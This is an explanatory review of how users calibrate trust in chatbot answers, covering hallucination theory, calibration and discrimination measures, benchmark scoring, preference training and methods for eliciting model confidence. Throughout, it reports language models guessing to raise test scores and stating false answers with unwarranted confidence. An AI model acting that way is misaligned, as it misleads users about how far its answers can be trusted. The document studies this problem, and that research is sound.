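# How users calibrate trust in fluent AI answers that express unwarranted confidence

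## What does it mean to trust an AI answer by the right amount?

Chatbots give right and wrong answers in much the same confident prose, so users have to decide how much to trust each one. Researchers study how well users do this under the name "trust calibration". A user's trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example of the difficulty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 9 May 2025 they asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms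 for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The actual dissertation was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which Kalai completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. None of the three models searched the web.

All three titles sound like computer science dissertations, and ChatGPT's answer even names the right university. A reader can't tell from the wording which parts to doubt. Someone who saw all three answers would know that at least two titles were wrong, even without knowing the real one, but a user who asks one chatbot sees only one answer.

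Later models did no better on a similar question. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three answers were wrong, and each was different. One was an investment fund supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange. GPT-5's answer began with a caveat that the letters could mean different things, but then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings.

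A chatbot runs on a language model, which gives each possible next word a probability and uses those probabilities to build an answer one word at a time. The model learns the probabilities from a very large body of writing. It learns fairly easily to produce fluent text, meaning text that is smooth, grammatical and easy to read, whether or not it is true, because grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. The title of one person's dissertation follows no such pattern and may appear there only a few times, or never. A sentence's fluency mainly reflects the large amount of English in the training data, so it is poor evidence that the sentence is true.

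What the three chatbots produced is usually called hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the first paper, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and attributes them partly to tests that reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confidence" has three meanings in this field. Stated confidence is the certainty an answer conveys, whether through its tone or through an explicit statement in words or numbers. Model confidence is the model's own probability that the answer is right, which investigators can read from the model but users normally do not see. User confidence is the probability the reader assigns to the answer being right.

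In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured model confidence and user confidence separately. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as its next output, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the chosen letter's probability as the model confidence. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". To measure user confidence, they asked people to read the question and the model's explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right.

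In an invented example from their paper, a model picks option C with a confidence of 0.46, but a reader of the accompanying explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The correct answer is A. The model's confidence figure would have warned the reader, but the explanation does not convey it. Their experiments with real readers found the same failure. Stated confidence is unwarranted when it is higher than the answer's chance of being right.

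A model's confidence is itself an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and it can be too high or too low.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence is calibrated when it matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers they rate as 80% likely to be right are right. The standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster uses.

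Calibration can be judged only over a group of answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) makes this point about software that acts on a model's probabilities. A reader who was 90% confident in the dissertation title ChatGPT gave was wrong, but that doesn't prove the reader was badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated reader would be wrong about one in ten such judgements.

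The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*. The term acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

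Discrimination means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Despite the geometrical name, it is easiest to understand by pairing answers. Take every possible pair made of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w} s(c_i, c_j), \qquad s(c_i,c_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i > c_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } c_i = c_j \\ 0 & \text{if } c_i < c_j \end{cases}$$

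The *N*ᵣ right answers have confidences *c*ᵢ, and the *N*_w wrong ones have confidences *c*ⱼ. The score is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and three users rate them all.

| User | Confidence given | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% to every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 |
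| B | 60% to every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% to 50 answers (45 right), 30% to the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | about 0.81 |

User A is overconfident by 30 points. User B is perfectly calibrated but has the same confidence in every answer, right or wrong. B therefore knows how accurate the chatbot is overall but cannot tell which answers are wrong.

User C's figure comes from pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 30%. Another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs are ties, which count half and so add 375. In the remaining 75, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so they add nothing. The total is 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.8125.

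Good discrimination can also go with bad calibration. If C had given confidences of 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 30%, the order of the answers and the AUC would be the same, but the calibration error would rise to about 0.30, almost as high as A's. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC because the confidence figures that models report about themselves are often on the wrong scale but may still put the answers in a useful order.

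Both measures need care. The formula Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so taken literally it would score users A and B at 0, as if they had ranked every wrong answer above every right one. ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so an error of 0.30 might come from too much confidence, too little, or a mixture. It also depends on how the investigator draws the bins, and it tends to come out too high when bins contain few answers. This is a problem in studies of people, who can rate only so many answers. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, each participant saw 40 questions, and the researchers calculated ECE for whole groups because the individual data were too sparse. A group can look calibrated even if half its members believe too much and half too little.

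### Trust and reliance

Trust is broader than user confidence, which is a belief about one answer. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that covers autopilots, factory controllers and other automated machinery, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a machine or another person.

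Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what the person does. Lee and See connect the two through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. With a chatbot, the reverse can easily happen when someone in a hurry doubts an answer and uses it anyway.

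Researchers who care about both trust and reliance have to measure both. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants first estimated the chance that the model's answer was right and then chose an answer of their own. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. That figure measures how often they relied on the model, but not whether they were right to, which depends on whether its answers were correct. People over-rely when they follow wrong answers and under-rely when they reject right ones.

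Lee and See say trust should match the capability of the automation and vary as that capability varies. They call this match "calibration". Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capability, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of it, leads to disuse. Their second term, "resolution", describes how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in capability changes trust only slightly. User B has no resolution because their trust is right on average but stays at 60% for everything.

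Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it also depends on how much trust differs between better and worse answers. A user could sort the answers as C does but give 61% to the better half and 59% to the worse. The AUC would still be 0.81 because the order is unchanged. But accuracy differs between the halves by 60 points and trust by only two, so the user is likely to treat both halves alike.

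Trust can also be more or less specific. Functional specificity means trusting a system for some tasks and not for others. Kalai and colleagues observe that language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. That record is no reason to believe a chatbot about an obscure person's birthday. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change, for instance when a chatbot that usually searches the web answers without searching.

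Trusting by the right amount doesn't always mean trusting less. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust up or down. This is one result from one set of conditions, but it is evidence against treating general suspicion as a safeguard. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

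To help with that, Lee and See want operators to know how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. They also separate trustworthy automation, which performs well, from *trustable* automation, whose users can tell when it will perform well. These aims can conflict because the best algorithms may be the hardest to understand, so Lee and See accept that a simpler, less capable machine is sometimes the better choice. By this standard, a chatbot answer on its own is not very trustable. The false dissertation titles, for example, came with no record of how often earlier answers about dissertations had been right.

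### The cost of trusting too much or too little

Lee and See's examples of overtrust are accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In their less dramatic example of distrust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. This difference is probably typical, because a crash gets investigated, while someone who dismisses a right answer may never find out it was right.

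How sure a user should be before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues works this out for the scoring of models, and the arithmetic carries over to users. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses *L* points, and ignoring an answer scores 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than zero only when

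$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The same level of confidence can justify a user in acting on an answer about the acronym but not on one about the elevator.

Comparing the three users shows how calibration and discrimination each affect the score. With a penalty of 1, A and B both act on all 100 answers and score 60 − 40 = 20 points. A's overconfidence doesn't lower the score here, because a calibrated confidence of 60% would have led to the same choices. User C acts only on the 50 answers rated at 90% and scores 45 − 5 = 40.

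With a penalty of 3, A still acts on everything and scores 60 − 120 = −60. B's 60% is below the threshold, so B ignores the chatbot and scores 0, which avoids A's loss but misses 60 right answers. C scores 45 − 15 = 30. Calibration kept B from losing points, but benefiting from the chatbot at these stakes also required discrimination. Even C follows five wrong answers and rejects 15 right ones. Some over-reliance and some under-reliance will remain as long as a user cannot perfectly tell right answers from wrong ones.

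The sums assume that a user who ignores the chatbot gains and loses nothing. In practice that user relies on something else, often their own judgement, which may be worse. When participants in multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues overrode the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The model's overall accuracy was around 50%, so participants tended to override it on questions where it was weaker, but they would still have done better to accept its answers. The models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are old, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. A specialist would have had more reason to override the model.

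## Why do chatbots state uncertain things with confidence?

During pretraining, a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer, and use test scores to choose between versions. False answers start in pretraining. The later stages could teach the model to hold back when it is unsure, but they often reward it for sounding certain.

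### Errors from learning to predict text

Mistakes in the training text cause some false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof shows that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it, because a model that reliably writes valid text must in effect be able to distinguish it from invalid text.

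A language model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge. The judge accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible but false texts, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture that is half true texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half false texts picked at random. Call the share of the mixture that the judge mislabels err_iiv, for "is it valid". The share of false texts that the model itself produces then satisfies

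$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid texts, which is tiny compared with |*E*| for something like a birthday. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own output and the training text fall above the cut-off. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

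The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of error the judge can make. It accepts a false text only if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each false text makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the mixture, so the model produces an accepted one more than twice as often as it appears there. The judge can also reject a true text because the model gives it too little probability. If such texts make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the mixture, a model with a small δ will also produce texts from below the cut-off about 20% of the time. Hardly any of that output can be true, because few true texts fall below the cut-off and each has a tiny probability. The model's error rate is therefore almost 20% when the judge's is 10%.

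Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone it has never read about, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the mixture. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

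To estimate how often a model will be in this position, Kalai and colleagues consider "arbitrary facts", which can't be worked out from one another. They borrow a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log, she should estimate a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared at all, so the birthdays the model gets wrong need not be the ones that appeared once.

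The exact bound is lower than the once-only share because some corrections are subtracted. One of them, for *N* training examples, is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, which lowers the 20% by about 12 percentage points when *N* is a million but only half a point when it is a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error rate is barely above the once-only share, so the bound can't be raised by much.

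Models also make errors that missing facts don't explain. Book and article references usually appear many times in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models also read words in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly answered 1. A better model can fix that kind of error, but reasoning can't recover a fact, such as someone's birthday, that was never in the training data.

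The theory also defines truth narrowly, at least in the earlier 2024 version by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that version is anything that could appear in the kind of document the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out.

The theory, where it applies, describes base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a database joined to a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Its output would look nothing like ordinary text, so it would be badly calibrated by the theory's measure, δ. But δ has little to do with whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. An assistant can say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text and still be right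 about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

Base models seem to contain useful information about how likely their answers are to be correct. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that gives rewards for the model's answers. An explanation of chatbot overconfidence therefore has to cover both why a model lacks a fact and why the finished chatbot doesn't express uncertainty about it.

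### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing gives a higher average score however small *p* is. A vague but true answer also scores 0. For example, Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but a model asked for the date would get no points for answering "sometime in autumn".

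Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. o4-mini therefore had the higher accuracy, although it made more than three and a half times as many errors. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time and o4-mini 21%. GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy was lower because it declined questions it could have gained points on by guessing. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

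Nine of the ten benchmarks reviewed in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing false statements could score 5 or 6.

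Right-or-wrong tests can make chatbots bluff only if developers build models to do well on them. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen up close how a developer uses such scores, and their claim that scores influence the choice of training data and methods is credible. But they don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from the pursuit of high scores.

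Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A test designer can choose a confidence threshold *t* and find the penalty *L* that goes with it by turning round the earlier rule for when a user should act on an answer:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need error penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. (The preprint misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) Giving partial credit equal to the threshold for declining to answer, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

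Some exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that test designers should tell the model what the penalty is, and do this in the benchmarks developers already care about. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily will score better under a light penalty and a more cautious one will score better under a heavy penalty, and neither can adapt.

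The *Nature* version of the paper tested whether this would change which methods look worth adopting. Four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and said "I don't know" if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Each arrow in the table goes from the average score without the safeguard to the score with it.

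| Model | No scoring rule stated: accuracy | No scoring rule stated: penalty of 1 | Told there is no penalty: accuracy | Told the equivalent of a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

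The first column shows that the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which for Gemini 3 Pro fell from 28% to 9%. In most uses, that seems worth losing 10 points of accuracy, but the model scores lower when answers are marked only right or wrong.

The safeguard helped in every case once the models were given the scoring rule. The gains in the accuracy column need careful interpretation, though, because they come from a different method. The safeguard makes a model decline to answer, so it couldn't be used when models were told never to decline. Instead, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers.

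Stating the rule also helped by itself. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 without the safeguard scored 0.05 when the penalty wasn't stated and 0.18 when it was, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. So these models could decline to answer more often than they normally did. The models nearly always declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

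A benchmark can state how confident a chatbot should be before it answers, but users rarely do, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their scoring also sorts responses into right, wrong and declined, with no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 2001". A chatbot could therefore score well without learning to express uncertainty in the answers it gives.

### Training on people's preferences

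How sure a chatbot sounds depends more directly on preference training. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one a rater would choose. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers without hedges, or the reward model gives such answers higher scores, the chatbot will learn to leave hedges out.

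Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether models from 2023 scored hedged replies lower. They gave a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions such as "What is the capital of X?", paired with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Because the replies stopped before giving an answer, the differences came from the wording and not from correctness.

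The raters' own choices were less lopsided. In the datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters mildly preferred plain text to hedged or emphatic text, and in direct comparisons they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. This preference is enough to teach overconfidence because, as Zhou and colleagues also found, readers take a plain statement as a confident one.

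Reward models usually turn the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first answer:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_a-R_b)}}$$

On that scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a chance of over 99%. A slight preference among raters seems to have become a very strong one in the reward model. The comparison is rough because the reward model learned from full answers, not openings alone.

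Zhou and colleagues asked models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families to say how certain they were. The base models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while models that had been through preference training used emphatic phrases more often. Across the nine publicly available models they tested, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, so emphatic answers were more likely to be correct but far less reliable than their wording implied.

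The rating data don't show why raters passed over hedged answers. A model may hedge more when its answer is poor, so raters may have been rejecting poor answers rather than the hedging. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem for reward models by attaching different confidence scores to copies of the same answer. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. When the researchers gave the high score to the worse answer of a pair and the low score to the better one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

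Leng and colleagues also compared two small open models before and after preference training. They asked each version to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while the later ones mostly gave high ratings. In further experiments on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, standard preference training generally improved accuracy but worsened both calibration and discrimination, so the models' stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

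Preference training doesn't have to make models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced false answers, including common misconceptions. Leng and colleagues changed the reward model to favour high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. On a set of school maths problems, one model's calibration error was then 6.44 points lower than after standard preference training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Overconfidence seems to come from what the reward favours, which developers can change.

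### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, also blamed tests that don't penalise errors when it launched AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge. On the test's difficult questions, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores questions the model declines to answer, which is equivalent to the penalty of 1 described above.

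The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one. "Guess rate" would be a better name. The figures from October and November 2026 vary widely. The rates for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press.

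| Model and reasoning setting | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

The 59% in the last row is the share of questions GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it didn't get right. It is not the share of its answers that are false. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 has a guess rate of 12 out of 20, or 60%, but only 13% of its answers are wrong. A second model that gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72 has a guess rate of only 10%, but 29% of its answers are wrong, so someone who believed everything would be misled more often per answer by the second model.

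Real models seem to show a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest main score, at 67. Those figures imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, for a guess rate of roughly 57%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guess rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, which a model can achieve by declining to answer nearly every question.

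The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model had good grounds for it. A perfectly calibrated model that answered only when its confidence was at least 90% would still be wrong sometimes, and each error would raise its rate. The formula also leaves out how sure an answer sounds. The questions are hard because the firm removed those that most models could already answer, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot misleads people about everyday matters.

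Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, and that OpenAI changed it to 2% a few hours later, when it revised several of its figures. Such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions the testers asked and what they divided by.

Even so, the spread is strong evidence that frequent guessing is not inevitable. All these models begin with pretraining, which creates the statistical pressure that Kalai and colleagues describe, yet some guess more than ten times as often as others when they don't have the answer. The rate can also change quickly within one company. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that it fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor.

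A model can know a lot and still have a low hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best main score on AA-Omniscience when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That score now counts towards the firm's overall ranking of models, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's rise in that ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. A developer can therefore now improve a model's position on at least one prominent leaderboard by teaching it to decline when it is unsure. The incentive is still fairly weak, because with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Most users would want it to be much surer than that before it answered a question about a drug dose.

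## Can a chatbot tell when it is likely to be wrong, and say so?

A chatbot needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right in order to decline or hedge at the right moments. Researchers can get this estimate in at least five ways, and the better methods separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Most chatbots don't include this information in their ordinary prose, so much of it never reaches the user.

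### Five ways to get a confidence figure

The most direct way is to look at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which are the chunks of text it writes one at a time. Multiplying them together would make long answers look doubtful just for being long, so researchers usually take an average. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use the geometric mean:

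$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of each one, given those before it. Suppose a model gives "Carnegie" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "Mellon" 0.98. The score is 0.7, although the model gave the full answer only about a 50% chance, because "Mellon" was almost certain to follow "Carnegie". The score can also be too low when a model splits its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

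This method takes almost no extra computation, but most commercial services don't release the probabilities it needs, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* It also works badly for models that reason at length before answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that their model usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens in its final answer had high probabilities whether the answer was right or wrong.

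A second method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia questions. This also uses the model's probabilities, but an investigator who can't access them can ask many times and count the replies instead. However, a model that lacks a fact may have no better basis for judging an answer than it had for writing one.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A second model compares the meanings, so that "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreeing. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define confidence as the share of extra answers that don't contradict the original:

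$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of extra answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

They used *k* = 20, so five contradictions would give a confidence of 0.75. A popular variant, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Sampling doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it means paying for ten or twenty answers instead of one. Sampling also can't detect an error the model makes every time, such as a misconception common in its training text.

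The remaining two methods use the text of the answer. One is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which takes only an extra instruction. The other is to convert the answer's hedges to a number, which requires some way of deciding how much confidence "I believe" or "probably" expresses.

Tao and colleagues compared all five. The table gives their results for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights, so researchers can inspect its probabilities. PopQA is a set of questions, many of them about obscure people and things.

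| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Stated percentage | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hedges, with no special instruction | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

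Three of the methods were useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, with AUCs above 0.7 on both tests. But no method was well calibrated on SimpleQA. Even the best was off by 34 points on average, so a user who took the raw figures at face value would badly misjudge how likely an answer was to be correct. Asking the model whether its answer was true was no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA.

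The ranking also changes from model to model. On SimpleQA, stated percentages had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-5-nano but 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sampling did best on average, although Tao and colleagues report no sampling results for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model's percentages would need their own test before anyone relied on them.

### Turning the signal into words

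A model can have a usable signal and still write as if it were certain. Yona and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this mismatch. They scored each statement in an answer for decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would give it on the wording alone, and compared that with the model's confidence from repeated sampling. For an answer containing *n* statements,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

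If an answer's wording suggests 95% confidence and the model's confidence is 40%, the gap is 0.55 and the faithfulness score is 0.45. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues averaged the score evenly over all levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores 0.5, because its gap falls steadily from 1 at zero confidence to 0 at full confidence.

In tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, none hedged when given an ordinary prompt. Their scores for how well their expressed confidence matched the consistency of their answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, but most scores hardly changed. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

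Faithfulness in this sense differs from accuracy. A model that repeats the same false answer twenty times and states it as fact gets a perfect faithfulness score, so a faithful hedge is useful only to the extent that the model's consistency predicts whether it is right.

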